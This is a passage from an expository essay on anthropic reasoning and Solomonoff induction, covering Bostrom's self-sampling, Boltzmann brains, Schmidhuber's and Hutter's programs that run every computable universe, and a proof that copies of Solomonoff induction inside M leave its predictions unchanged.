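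For any data stream x, some brain in such a universe remembers having received exactly x. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, asks what could count as evidence against a theory that describes such a universe. Suppose theory A puts the temperature of the background radiation left over from the early universe at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and theory B puts it at 5 degrees. Both describe a universe with countless observers, and under each theory one observer in a million has a false record of the other value. (That share is far too high, but it keeps the numbers manageable.) Astronomers on Earth measure 2.7 degrees. It is practically certain under both theories that someone has a record of 2.7 degrees, so learning this leaves their odds unchanged.

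Some physicists accept this conclusion. Azhar and colleagues discuss an argument by James Hartle and Mark Srednicki that an observation only establishes that at least one instance of our data exists. If two theories both guarantee an instance, the data cannot distinguish between them, however many copies either implies. Azhar and colleagues test this rule on a textbook problem. One urn contains 2 white and 8 black balls, and another contains 8 white and 2 black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a white ball from it. In the standard answer, the probability that they picked the first urn falls from 1/2 to 1/5. But if the draw only establishes that the urn contains at least one white ball, the probability stays at 1/2, because both urns were already known to contain one.

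### Bostrom's random sample

To solve this problem, Bostrom proposes the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from all past, present and future observers. The evidence then changes from "someone has a record of 2.7 degrees" to "I have a record of 2.7 degrees". This evidence has a probability of 0.999999 under theory A and 0.000001 under theory B. If the two theories were equally credible beforehand, A is now about a million times more credible than B.

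The assumption therefore counts location in the likelihood, as the compromise at the end of the previous section did, and penalizes theory B by about 20 bits.

Bostrom supports the assumption with thought experiments. In the simplest, a hundred prisoners sit in separate cells, and they all know that ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Most people he asked agreed that a prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90% of them win. He admits that this is not yet a proof, because a rule that told each prisoner by name which colour to bet on could make all of them win. But no prisoner has the information needed to pick that rule out from the many useless ones. He adds that if the prisoners all shared any other degree of confidence, an outsider could offer them bets on which the group was certain to lose money overall. How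 the prisoners got into their cells doesn't matter, as long as they know nothing about it that bears on the colour.

The same assumption lets us reject Boltzmann's proposal. Small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so most observers in his universe would find themselves in an ordered region just large enough to keep them alive. We see order as far as telescopes reach. A few observers in such a universe do see this much order, but a random observer almost certainly would not. Bostrom calculates that even someone who started out 99.999999% confident in the theory should reject it on this evidence.

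### Who belongs in the sample

The difficulty is to say what one is a sample of. Bostrom shows why this matters with a fair coin. On tails, God creates one room with a black-bearded man in it. On heads, he also creates a second room with a red-bearded man. You find that your beard is black. On tails that was certain, and on heads it had a probability of 1/2, so the probability of heads drops to

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

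If the second room contains a stone instead of the red-bearded man, the probability of heads remains 1/2, because you could not have been the stone. If it contains a chimpanzee or a Neanderthal, the answer depends on whether they count as observers, which Bostrom leaves open. He is equally unsure about people who don't understand the reasoning, people who never think of applying it, and superintelligent computers.

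The choice matters only when the competing theories disagree about how many observers of each kind there are. If polar bears occupy ten of the blue cells in the prison, a prisoner who knows that she isn't a bear assigns a probability of 80/90 to being in a blue cell, whether or not the bears are counted. But cosmological theories disagree about numbers of observers by enormous factors.

Bostrom also considers replacing observers with observer-moments, so that longer lives count for more. Someone who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another, with no memory of the move, should be 2/3 confident of being in the first room. Measuring these moments by subjective time would give a mind on a fast computer more weight than the same mind on a slow one. The sample then depends on how one divides up experience as well as on whom one includes.

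### Indifference among observers who share all their beliefs

Azhar and colleagues try to remove the arbitrariness by making the class as narrow as possible. They start from a distinction between two kinds of probability. A cosmological theory supplies third-person probabilities, which describe the universe as it would look from outside. An experimenter needs first-person probabilities for what she herself will see. To get from one to the other, they define her subjective state as everything she believes about herself and her surroundings at an instant, whether true or false. Their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference tells her to make predictions as if she were a random draw from all the observers in that state, across all the universes the theory allows. In a formula, the probability that a statement is true of her is

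(sum of P(U) × m(U)) / (sum of P(U) × n(U)).

The sums run over the possible universes U (not the universal machine), and P(U) is the probability the theory gives to U. n(U) is the number of observers in U who are in her state, and m(U) is the number of those observers for whom the statement is true.

Their example is a theory with two possible universes. The first has a probability of 1/3 and contains one observer in her state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has a probability of 2/3 and contains two, one of whom will have a heart attack. The formula gives

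(1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 3/5.

If one weighted the universes only by their own probabilities and split each universe's weight evenly among the observers in it, the answer would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The principle gives a different answer because it gives a universe more weight when it contains more observers in the right state. Azhar and colleagues insist that this applies only to the possible universes within one theory. They do not treat a theory as more credible because it implies more observers, since any theory could then be made more credible by postulating a huge population.

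Hartle and Srednicki had objected to this style of reasoning on the grounds that no physical process selected us at random. Azhar and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which five identical clones wake up in identical rooms. Each clone has a creation number from 1 to 5, set by the order in which the experimenters made them, and a second number from 1 to 5, assigned by lottery. If the two numbers are presented only as X and Y, no clone can tell which one came from the lottery, even after a hundred rounds and with everyone's results pooled. So it would make no sense to assign a probability of 1/5 to each value of one number but refuse to do so for the other.

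The narrow class also avoids an objection that the same two critics make with a parable. They imagine a theory on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and vastly outnumber humans, and they call it absurd to reject that theory because it makes humans atypical. Azhar and colleagues agree. Humans already know that they don't live on Jupiter, so the narrow class excludes the Jovians, who are not in the same subjective state.

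Because everyone in this narrow class has received the same data stream x, any theory that contains x at all gives it a probability of 1, and only later data can distinguish between theories. *Testing the Multiverse* (2017) instead counts every observer, including those who see something quite different from what we see. It concludes that if a theory says most observers are brains floating in empty space, our observation that we are not already counts against it.

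The binary sequence shows that this choice can change which theory an observer should believe. If each occurrence of x is treated as an observer, indifference among them gives the next bit a probability of 1/2, as before. Suppose that the laws of physics take 100,000 bits and the counting program 100 (both figures invented), and that someone weights theories by the length of their world programs. The counting program starts out favored by a factor of 2^99,900. Each bit that physics predicts with certainty halves this factor, so the two theories are level after 99,900 such bits. An observer who counts everything received since birth passed that point long ago, but one who counts only future data should, for now, believe in the counting program.

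Azhar and colleagues suggest dealing with old evidence by imagining the time before anyone knew it, choosing prior probabilities for that time, and updating from there. This widens the class to everyone who shares the earlier memories. They concede that people find it hard to choose such priors without being influenced by what they have learned since. M avoids this problem because it evaluates every program on the whole data stream, starting from the first bit.

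Infinite universes pose a further problem. Suppose that infinitely many observers will see a 0 next and infinitely many will see a 1. The fraction who see a 0 depends on the order in which we list them. If we alternate between the two groups, the fraction is one half. If we list two observers who see a 0 for every one who sees a 1, it is two thirds, even though the observers are the same. Finding a justified way to order or weight them is what cosmologists call the measure problem.

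### When chance observers are the majority

Suppose a theory implies that most observers in a given state are Boltzmann brains. A typical Boltzmann brain is alone in a thermal bath and dissolves almost at once. An observer in that state who trusts the theory, and considers herself equally likely to be any of these observers, should therefore expect her surroundings to vanish in the next moment. Don Page pointed out in 2008 that the standard cosmological model with a stable vacuum has this consequence. He suggested that the vacuum might decay within billions of years, before Boltzmann brains could outnumber ordinary observers.

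*Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (Page, 2017) treats the continued existence of the world as ordinary evidence, and argues that conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to make theories in which most observers are Boltzmann brains very improbable. Carroll thinks the problem with these theories is more basic. If such a theory is true, I am probably a brain whose memories are accidents, including my memories of the evidence for the theory. He calls such theories cognitively unstable, because they cannot be true and justifiably believed at the same time. Azhar and colleagues agree with Carroll and doubt Page's argument, because a reader who may be a Boltzmann brain cannot rely on having checked it correctly.

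They illustrate this with two theories, each with a probability of 1/2. Under the first, every observer in my state is ordinary. Under the second, only one in a million is ordinary and the rest are brains. There is then a 50% chance that the first theory is true and I am ordinary, a chance of just under 50% that the second is true and I am a brain, and a one in two million chance that the second is true and I am ordinary, and so able to do science. They conclude that a theory like the second is useless for science and that nobody can show it to be false.

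In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Srednicki and Hartle respond by no longer giving equal weight to every observer who has our data. They pair each theory with a separate assumption about which of these observers we are, and use experiments to test the two together. Equal weights make no firm predictions if Boltzmann brains dominate, so one can put all the weight on locations near a Big Bang, where ordinary observers live. The resulting predictions succeed, which Srednicki and Hartle take as support for the assumption. Azhar and colleagues object that the same freedom would rescue almost any theory. In a large enough universe, someone measures a background temperature of 5 degrees, and assuming that we are that observer turns 5 degrees into a prediction. This objection is sound if the weights can be chosen after the data are in, but it has less force if a general rule fixes them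 in advance, as in Solomonoff induction.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly argues that Boltzmann brains are a kind of No Free Lunch theorem, not a defect of particular cosmologies. On this account, most possible continuations of a given set of memories are noise, so observers with no initial preference among hypotheses would have to conclude that they are probably Boltzmann brains, even in a universe that contains none. A universal prior allows observers to regard themselves as ordinary, even in a universe full of Boltzmann brains.

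The number of bits needed to specify an observer's location suggests why this might work. An ordinary observer lives fairly soon after the Big Bang, so her coordinates take fewer than a thousand bits even at the finest resolution. The first brain with her memories is likely to appear only after a time so long that a typical moment in it takes more than 10^69 bits to write down. Infinitely many more follow, but the weights of all the addresses in a universe add up to at most 1, and brains with her memories occupy only a minute share of those addresses. Their combined weight should therefore remain far below hers.

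The argument gives more weight to observers whose positions are easy to describe, which violates the indifference principle. Azhar and colleagues would say that an observer who cannot tell her own situation from that of a brain in the distant future has no reason to give that brain less weight just because its position takes longer to describe.

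## A program that runs every computable universe

The list of binary numbers contains our universe only as one string of digits among all the others. A somewhat longer program generates universes from their laws, including our own universe if its laws are computable. The brute-force search objection depends on this longer program, which predates the 2012 dispute. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, introduces it with a story about a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes on one very large computer. By a possible universe, Schmidhuber means a computable one, in which time passes in discrete steps and a finite number of bits describes the state at each step.

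### Running every program at once

The search program starts from a list of all programs in order of length: the empty program, 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on. Schmidhuber treats the output of each program as the history of a universe. Commas in the output separate successive states of the universe, and the state before the first comma is the big bang. Many of these universes are dull. Some stop after a few states, and one of his examples contains only commas.

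Running the programs one after another would fail, because the first one that never stops would occupy the computer forever. Dovetailing avoids this by alternating between programs. The first program runs on every second step (1, 3, 5, ...), the second on every second step of those remaining (2, 6, 10, ...), the third on every second step of those still left (4, 12, 20, ...), and so on. The k-th program therefore gets one step in every 2^k, and the computer eventually reaches every step of every program. A universe's inhabitants can't notice the interruptions, because their clocks are part of that universe and stop with it.

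Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) compared dovetailing with two other schedules. The crudest lists all bit strings in order of length, so a stream of n ones appears only around the 2^n-th string, whereas dovetailing produces it in a number of steps proportional to n. But dovetailing can still slow a program enormously. A 16,000-bit program is roughly number 2^16,000 on its list of programs, so it gets only about one step in every 2^(2^16,000).

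The third schedule, which Schmidhuber calls FAST, works in phases. In phase i it runs every program of length up to i for 2^(i − length) steps, so a program's share of the computing time depends on its length rather than its number. The 16,000-bit program gets about one step in 2^16,000. M does not depend on running time, so the difference affects only priors that penalise slow programs, such as the speed prior he derives from FAST.

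### One string for all the universes

In Solomonoff induction every program prints a single string, so the search program has to merge the histories of all the universes into one string. Hutter arranges the universes in an infinite matrix, with one row for each program and one column for each bit. A program that printed the matrix row by row would never finish the first row, so the search program follows the diagonals, alternately downwards and upwards. The numbers in this table show the order in which it prints the first few bits.

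| Program | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 19 |
| 00 | 7 | 14 | 18 | 25 |

Reading digits 6, 8, 13, 19 and so on recovers the universe of program 1. A simple formula, the same for every universe, gives the position of any bit from its row and column.

But many programs stop or fall into an endless loop, which leaves gaps in their rows. If the search program waited for a missing bit, it would never print anything else. Hutter offers two remedies. The first is a machine that can write its output in any order. Every place on the tape starts out marked as undefined, and the machine can replace each mark once, with a 0 or a 1. The second is to print the bits in the order in which the dovetailing produces them. Their positions then no longer follow a simple formula, but an extraction program can find them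 by repeating the same schedule.

Hutter points out that using a machine that prints a matrix directly, which might seem more natural, would be no easier than the original problem. One would have to run every program with a matrix as its output, and together these matrices would fill a three-dimensional array.

### Why the whole set is cheaper than most of its members

Schmidhuber claims that computing all universes takes much less information than computing one arbitrarily chosen universe. Nearly all histories of a million bits need a program of almost a million bits, by the same counting argument that showed why most strings have no short address, but a program that prints every such history needs only a loop and a stopping point. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a similar example with real numbers. Most real numbers have no finite description, because there are more real numbers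 than finite descriptions, yet a short program can compute every finite beginning of every real number. *Where does all the randomness come from?*, a post on a mailing list about such theories, calls this contrast between the whole set and its members one of the list's main motivations.

Schmidhuber thinks our universe is one of the few highly regular ones in the set, in which every electron seems to behave like every other and buttered bread reliably falls to the floor. A short program might therefore generate it. But if quantum events are truly random, a program that generates only our universe's history must be longer, because it has to contain the outcome of every random event. The search program doesn't have to contain them because it runs all the outcomes.

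Many-worlds makes the same saving over collapse theories, and Schmidhuber describes it as an automatic by-product of his construction. In his version, different programs produce identical histories up to some point and different ones afterwards, so the universes don't actually split. An observer's data stream x therefore appears in many rows of the matrix, and the observer cannot tell which row is hers.

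Schmidhuber doesn't claim that the low cost of the whole set tells us what to expect. When he asks whether a short program runs our universe, he says that an answer requires a prior over programs, and he uses the universal prior, applied to whole histories instead of one observer's data. In the later paper he writes this as a formula. For every universe w that contains you,

the probability that you are in w is proportional to the prior probability of w.

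Your existence only rules out the universes without you, so the relative weights of the remaining universes have to come from the prior. Schmidhuber also rejects the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that all mathematical structures have equal weight, because there are infinitely many structures, and infinitely many equal weights above zero can't add up to 1. He thus accepted step 7 of the brute-force objection, that the search program predicts nothing until someone assigns weights to its universes, well before the objection appeared on LessWrong.

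### A theory of the universe and a theory of the observer

Hutter's response is to change what counts as a theory. He lists five things that a complete theory of everything has to specify:

- the initial conditions;
- the law by which the universe evolves;
- the location of the observer;
- the outcomes of random events, if there are any;
- what the observer is able to perceive.

The world program q supplies the first two, and the extraction program s supplies the observer's location and perceptual abilities. For a theory that involves chance, Hutter adds −log2 of the probability the theory gives to the data. The same calculation, using Born rule probabilities, gave 469 bits for the record of 1,000 measurements.

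He replaces the observer with a video camera to avoid arguments about human perception. The program q generates the universe as a string of bits, and s computes the camera's recording from that string. When s needs a bit that q has not written yet, the machine runs q until the bit exists, so s can start producing the recording even if the universe is infinite and q never finishes.

His selection principle is then:

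**Among all pairs (q, s) whose output begins with x, choose the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).**

The chosen pair predicts the future simply by continuing to run.

Astronomy illustrates the trade-off between the two lengths. Suppose that x consists of all the astronomical tables available in 1600. A geocentric world program produces positions as seen from the Earth, so its extraction program can be short. A heliocentric one produces orbits around the Sun, so its extraction program has to convert them to the view from a moving Earth. If both fit the tables perfectly, the heliocentric pair is shorter only when its q is shorter by more than the conversion adds. Neither fits perfectly, so Hutter adds to each pair a table of the bits it gets wrong. This table is longer for the geocentric theory, which is less accurate.

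Counting bridge rules does favour observer-centred theories, as critics complain, but in this example only by the length of a coordinate transformation. A theory with better laws can easily make up that difference, since its accuracy saves more description length the more data it has to explain.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, adopts Hutter's rule but disputes what the data stream should contain. Hutter suggests that for humans it could be the signals from the sensory nerves. Leuenberger replies that damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same, so he takes the state of the whole brain as the data. On his figures, an arbitrary brain state would need a description in the petabyte range, around 10^16 bits. A state that some human brain actually had should need far fewer,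 because one can specify the laws of physics and then the place to look. (He assumes that physics is deterministic, which spares him the bits for random events.)

### The constant overhead

The search program is a world program like any other, so Hutter's principle applies to it too. Call it d, and suppose that an ordinary pair (q, s) reproduces x. One of the rows that d generates is the universe of q. An extraction program for d can therefore work as follows:

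1. A fixed routine r reads q from the input tape and treats it as the name of a row.
2. r collects the bits of that row from the output of d.
3. s reads the observer's data from those bits, exactly as it did before.

The result is x again, and every later prediction is also the same. The length of the new pair is

Length(d) + Length(r) + Length(q) + Length(s).

The first two terms don't depend on q, s or x, so whatever theory physicists come up with, the search program with the right location bits is longer than the ordinary pair by at most a constant. The routine r has to recognise where q ends, but this doesn't add to the difference, because a machine that runs an ordinary pair from a single tape has to do the same.

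A cleverer address would not let the search program do much better than ordinary theories. Suppose a short extraction program t obtains x from the output of d without naming q. Then one can join d and t into a single program that runs d internally and prints only x. This program is itself a row in the matrix, and it is an ordinary theory whose extraction program merely copies the output. Its length exceeds Length(d) + Length(t) by at most another constant.

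If d and t together were 5,000 bits shorter than physics with its location bits, there would be a direct program for x that is shorter than physics by about the same amount. Solomonoff induction would already favor that program over physics, whether or not any other universe exists. Running everything can make a good theory easier to find, since the search program will get to it eventually, but an observer still needs about as many bits to point to it.

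Hutter describes the search program alone as a theory of nothing, and its combination with a conventional theory as a good complete theory that is slightly too long.

### The budget in bits

Hutter also estimates that the standard model of particle physics and gravity would fill about three pages in formal logic, including some 20 measured constants and the mathematical definitions. A program that simulates the universe would take about ten pages, or 20,000 eight-bit characters, which is 160,000 bits. The shortest program might need only a tenth of this, or 16,000 bits. He calls these numbers a rule-of-thumb guess, and the axioms of the combined theory are probably not consistent.

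To specify the observer's location, he counts about 10^11 galaxies, 10^11 stars per galaxy and three generations of stars, which makes 3 × 10^22 stars. If they are numbered by date of creation, picking out the Sun takes log2(3 × 10^22), or about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes another 3 bits, and one person from 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits.

Suppose the search program, including the routine r, is 1,000 bits long. This figure is invented, but it leaves plenty of room for a loop, a schedule and an interpreter.

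| | Physics | Search program |
|---|---|---|
| World program | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| Choice of universe | 0 | 16,000 |
| Sun, Earth and person | 111 | 111 |
| **Total if location is free** | **16,000** | **1,000** |
| **Total if location is charged** | **16,111** | **17,111** |

If location bits are free, the search program needs 15,000 fewer bits than the program that states the laws of physics directly, or 159,000 fewer with the higher estimate for physics. Even the smaller difference gives it more than 10^4,500 times as much prior weight. If location bits count, the search program needs 1,000 more bits, because its address has to specify the laws of physics. This difference is the same for both estimates of physics, since both totals now include the laws.

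The budget omits the instructions for recognising stars, planets and people in a simulated universe, which are needed to number them. Those instructions could be avoided by giving the observer's four coordinates in space and time instead, at about 200 bits each even at the finest resolution. The budget also omits the instructions that turn particles into a data stream, and the outcomes of quantum measurements, which could take far more bits than everything else combined. Including any of these would add the same amount to both totals, so the difference would remain 1,000 bits.

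Hutter calls the search program "nearly as good" as an ordinary theory, and in length it is, since 17,111 bits is only about 6% more than 16,111. But the extra 1,000 bits reduce its weight by a factor of about 10^301. The two pairs predict exactly the same data, so no observation will ever change this ratio, and a predictor can ignore it. The ratio matters to someone who wants to know whether the other universes exist, but it depends on the choice of machine. On a universal machine with the search program built in, the difference could shrink to a few bits. The conclusion that the search program loses its enormous lead once location bits are counted is much more robust than any conclusion about how improbable the other universes are.

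### Ockham's razor from a random draw

Hutter nevertheless uses the assumption that all computable universes exist to argue that an observer who is equally likely to be in any of them should expect to be in a simple one. His premise, which he calls the universal self-sampling assumption, is that before any data arrive, an observer is equally likely to be in the universe of any program with at most L bits. At the end of the argument, he lets L grow without limit. To keep the proof short, he also assumes that observers see their entire universe from its beginning, so s is not needed and x is the first part of the universe's string.

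Let l be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. As in the counting that produced M, there are about 2^(L−l) ways to extend this program to length L with bits it never reads, but each extension now represents a possible location for an observer.

Some programs for x might not be extensions of the shortest one. Hutter appeals to a theorem of algorithmic information theory that says a string with very many long programs must also have a short one. The shortest program for x has l bits by definition, so the total number of programs for x can't be much greater than 2^(L−l).

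Next, take one particular way in which the universe could continue, and let l′ be the length of the shortest program that prints x followed by this continuation. About 2^(L−l′) programs do so. The probability of the continuation, given x, is the ratio of the two numbers:

2^(L−l′) / 2^(L−l) = 2^(−(l′−l)).

Because L has dropped out, the most probable continuation is the one that needs the fewest extra bits. The shortest program for x already produces a continuation that needs none. If it takes 40 extra bits to specify that gravity will reverse on a certain date, the probability of that reversal is about 2^(−40), or one in a trillion.

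A random draw from the list of binary numbers gave even odds on every next bit because it selected positions in a string rather than programs. Hutter emphasises that his premise does not explicitly favour short programs. Most programs with at most L bits have close to L bits, so a random draw from them seems, if anything, to favour long ones.

Unlike Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, this premise doesn't require deciding who counts as an observer. Hutter draws from all programs, including those whose universes contain no life, and uses the data stream to eliminate the wrong ones.

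### What a critic can deny

One premise is that the universe is computable. Sterkenburg considers this a restrictive inductive assumption that is hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Schervish's quip that the limits of computability hamper statisticians but not, as far as Schervish knows, nature. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) summarises Sterkenburg's related argument that attempts to derive Ockham's razor in this framework reduce to an assumption of computability, which undermines them as a justification. Hutter defends the assumption as very weak. He thinks that believing the world has *some* computable structure is at least as safe as believing that classical logic is a good way to reason about it.

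A defender could also claim more modestly that our methods are computable even if nature is not. The mixture of all computable predictors would then do almost as well as any method we could use. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's attempt to defend induction as a method that succeeds whenever any method can. He finds that Putnam's argument applies to this defense too, because the mixture is not itself computable.

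The equal weighting of programs is easier to attack than computability. Suppose we draw from all 20-bit programs, and one universe's shortest program has 10 bits while another's has 18. Because the unread bits can take any value, the first universe has 1,024 programs and the second has only 4, so the odds are 256 to 1. If we counted each distinct universe once, the odds would be even. Hutter is right that his draw isn't defined in terms of simplicity, but a 20-bit program with ten unread bits is effectively a 10-bit program. The draw favors simple universes because it counts the 1,024 versions of that program as separate places an observer could be.

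Counting every distinct universe once cannot work for the whole set because, as Schmidhuber points out, infinitely many equal weights cannot sum to one. Any distribution over infinitely many universes has to favour simplicity in a weak sense. At most a million universes can each have a weight of one in a million or more, so every universe whose shortest program exceeds some length has a smaller weight. But this leaves the order of the first million open, and nearly all the evidence that scientists use to compare theories concerns universes at the simple end of the list. Getting the specific weights 2^(−l) requires counting programs on a particular machine, and Neth's contrived machines would favour different universes.

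The proof doesn't need the assumption that all the universes exist. If there were only one universe, and fair coin flips had chosen its program, every number in the calculation would stay the same. The argument therefore doesn't support the existence of other universes, although Hutter offers a separate reason to believe in them. He considers the search program safer than any specific theory, because new data can refute the specific theory but not the claim that everything computable exists. This doesn't make predictions safer, because an observer who relies on the search program still has to use some address rqs to predict anything. If the laws in q fail tomorrow, she needs a new q as much as a physicist who believes in one universe does.

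Real observers see only a tiny part of their universe, so the simplification about s doesn't hold for them. Without it, we have to draw the observer's location as well as the universe, and Hutter assumes that the algorithms for both are random. Locations with short descriptions then get more weight, so someone who accepts the indifference principle of Azhar and colleagues can agree with the argument about universes but not with this weighting of locations.

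Finally, Hutter acknowledges a complication with the "≈". Nearly as many programs can disagree with the shortest one about the future as agree with it, just as sixteen 14-bit programs could match the total weight of one 10-bit program in the first example. He says this seldom causes trouble in practice but can in theory. His remedy is to weigh all the programs that fit the data, as M does, instead of choosing a single best theory.

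### Observers as interpreters

Standish, in *Why Occam's Razor*, tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming a universal machine. Schmidhuber's construction needs a computer that runs the universes, and Standish regards this as no better and no worse than postulating a final set of physical laws. He starts instead from the set of all infinite bit strings, none more likely than any other. The complete set contains no information, he says, because it doesn't fix the value of any bit.

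In his account, an observer reads the beginning of a string and attaches a meaning to it after a finite time. If she settles on a meaning after n bits, all strings that begin with those n bits look the same to her, regardless of the later bits. These strings are a fraction 2^(−n) of all strings. Meanings that need fewer bits therefore cover more of the set, and the total fraction of strings with a given meaning has the same form as the universal prior, with the observer in place of U. Observers should therefore expect to find themselves in one of the simplest worlds that can contain them.

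Standish uses this to answer what the philosopher John Leslie calls the failure of induction. If every possible universe exists, there seem to be far more ways for ours to become disorderly tomorrow than to continue as before. Standish replies that disorderly futures are numerous but have long descriptions. Describing air molecules that form a fire-breathing dragon, he says, would require specifying the states of some 10^30 molecules, and the probability falls exponentially with the number of bits. This overstates the number of bits needed, since a short program might describe a dragon without listing its molecules one by one. But even a thousand extra bits would make the dragon too improbable to worry about.

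The argument depends heavily on the kind of observer. If she registered every bit, each string of n bits would be a separate meaning with a share of 2^(−n), and she could predict nothing, just as in the universe of random digits. Standish therefore requires observers to treat many different strings as equivalent and to ignore small errors, as brains and neural networks do, unlike most Turing machines. He attributes this ability to evolution, which favors animals that can quickly tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock. But evolution can favor this ability only in a world already regular enough for past lions to be a guide to future ones, and the derivation was supposed to explain that regularity.

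## Solomonoff induction as one of its own hypotheses

private_messaging's other charge against the search program was that it puts one Solomonoff induction inside another. The charge holds if location bits are free. If they count, M does contain complete copies of Solomonoff induction, but they leave its predictions exactly as they were, however much weight they have.

### A prefix that runs U on the rest of its input

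U can simulate every machine of its kind, and U is itself a machine of that kind. Some string of bits therefore instructs U to simulate U. Call this string r. When U reads r followed by a program p, it writes what it would have written on p alone:

U(rp) = U(p), for every program p.

Once location bits are counted, the search program can serve as a slow version of r. A prefix can make U run all programs by dovetailing but print only the output of the program spelled out by the rest of the input. U reads another bit of that program only when the program needs one. The dovetailing is unnecessary, since U could run that program directly, but running time doesn't affect M. For M, the slow prefix therefore differs from r only in being longer, and everything below applies to both.

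Hutter proved the constant overhead by comparing a single program of this type with its direct counterpart. But the objection about induction inside induction concerns all the programs that begin with such a prefix, because together they make up the inner induction.

### The constant share

The following derivation does not seem to appear in the literature in this form. Wood and colleagues split M into a sum over machines, and the derivation applies the same step to the case where the simulated machine is U itself. For any data stream x of at least one bit, we add up the weights of all minimal programs for x that begin with r.

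1. Each of these programs has the form rp, so the total is the sum of 2^(−length(rp)).
2. The length of rp is length(r) + length(p), so each term equals 2^(−length(r)) · 2^(−length(p)).
3. The factor 2^(−length(r)) is the same in every term, so it can move in front of the sum.
4. The program rp is minimal for x exactly when p is. After reading r, U reads and writes just as it would on p alone, so it has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x.
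5. What remains is the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs for x, which is M(x).

**The programs that begin with r therefore contribute exactly 2^(−length(r)) · M(x).**

Coin flips give the same answer more quickly. If fair coin flips fill the input tape, the tape begins with r with probability 2^(−length(r)). If it does, the flips after r are still fair, so the probability that the output begins with x is again M(x).

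Dividing the contribution by M(x) gives the copies' share of the total weight, 2^(−length(r)). This doesn't depend on x, so the share is the same after a million bits of data as after one. For the next bit, the copies assign a 1 the probability

2^(−length(r)) · M(x1) / (2^(−length(r)) · M(x)) = M(x1)/M(x),

which is M's own prediction. All the other programs together have the remaining weight, (1 − 2^(−length(r))) · M(x), and the same division shows that they make this prediction too. Someone could delete every copy from the sum without changing a single prediction.

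The stream 010101 from the first example shows why the copies never gain weight relative to the other programs. A 10-bit program predicted a 0 and a 14-bit program predicted a 1, with odds of 16 to 1 in favor of the 0. If r has 10 bits, there are also copies of these programs with 20 and 24 bits, copies of the copies with 30 and 34 bits, and so on. The odds are 16 to 1 at every level. If the next bit is a 1, the 10-bit program and all its copies drop out of the sum, so the copies lose the same fraction of their weight as the originals.

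In Bayesian updating, each new bit multiplies a hypothesis's share by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that bit, divided by the probability the whole mixture assigned to it. For an exact copy of the mixture, these probabilities are equal, so its share never changes.

The same thing happens in a branch of learning theory where a learner combines the forecasts of several experts. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, analyse an algorithm that scores each expert by the difference between the learner's losses and the expert's own. For an expert who always repeats the learner's forecast, this difference is zero. They also allow experts to abstain, or "sleep", and the algorithm treats both losses as zero in those rounds. A copy of the learner therefore has the same effect on the scores as an expert who always abstains.

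### How much weight the copies have

Programs that begin with rr contain a copy inside a copy. Since U(rrp) = U(rp) = U(p), their share is 2^(−2·length(r)), and a third level multiplies that by another 2^(−length(r)). The table gives these shares for three lengths of r. The share in each column includes the shares to its right, because a program that begins with rrr also begins with r.

| Length of r | Begins with r | Begins with rr | Begins with rrr |
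|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 1.07 billion |
| 100 bits | 1 in 1.3 × 10^30 | 1 in 1.6 × 10^60 | 1 in 2.0 × 10^90 |

An infinite regress would require an input tape consisting of r repeated forever. On that input, U would keep setting up new simulations and never write anything. The tape therefore contributes nothing to M(x), and coin flips produce it with probability zero.

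In the first row, half of all the weight belongs to copies, which may look worrying. It is easy to build a machine W with this property. W reads one bit. If the bit is 0, W passes the rest of the input to U. If it is 1, W starts again on the rest of the input. The single bit 1 then plays the same role for W as r does for U.

A 10-bit program for U becomes an 11-bit program for W, with a 0 in front. It also has a copy of 12 bits that begins with 10, another of 13 bits that begins with 110, and so on. Their weights add up to

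2^(−11) + 2^(−12) + 2^(−13) + ... = 2^(−10),

which is the weight the program had on U. As this holds for every program, W and U define exactly the same prior. W gives half its weight to copies, yet an observer who switched from U to W would never notice a difference in any prediction.

Most hypotheses would make the predictions much worse if they started with so much weight. Suppose the one-bit prefix made the machine copy the rest of its input to the output, as the 12-bit coin-tossing program did. The hypothesis of a fair coin would then start with half the weight. After 010101, its weight would still be 2^(−1) · 2^(−6), or 1/128, while the two programs that follow a rule would have a combined weight of about 1/1,927. The probability that the next bit is 0 would be only about 53%, down from 94%. A copy of M with the same initial weight would leave that probability at 94%.

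### The mixture that contains itself

A similar result holds when M is instead defined as a mixture of all semimeasures that are computable from below. M is itself such a semimeasure, so it is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with some weight w.

This might seem circular, as if one had to know M in order to calculate M. But the mixture is a sum over machines, each of which has a finite table of rules, and nobody needs to know M to write down the list of machines. U simply turns out to be on it. If N(x) stands for the weighted sum of all the other members, then

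M(x) = w · M(x) + N(x), and so M(x) = N(x) / (1 − w).

The other members determine M completely, whatever the value of w. Suppose we modify W so that it reads ten bits at a time, passes the rest of the input to U only if all ten are 0, and otherwise starts again. The copies then hold 1,023/1,024 of the weight, or about 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% still determines every prediction, and the prior is again the same as U's.

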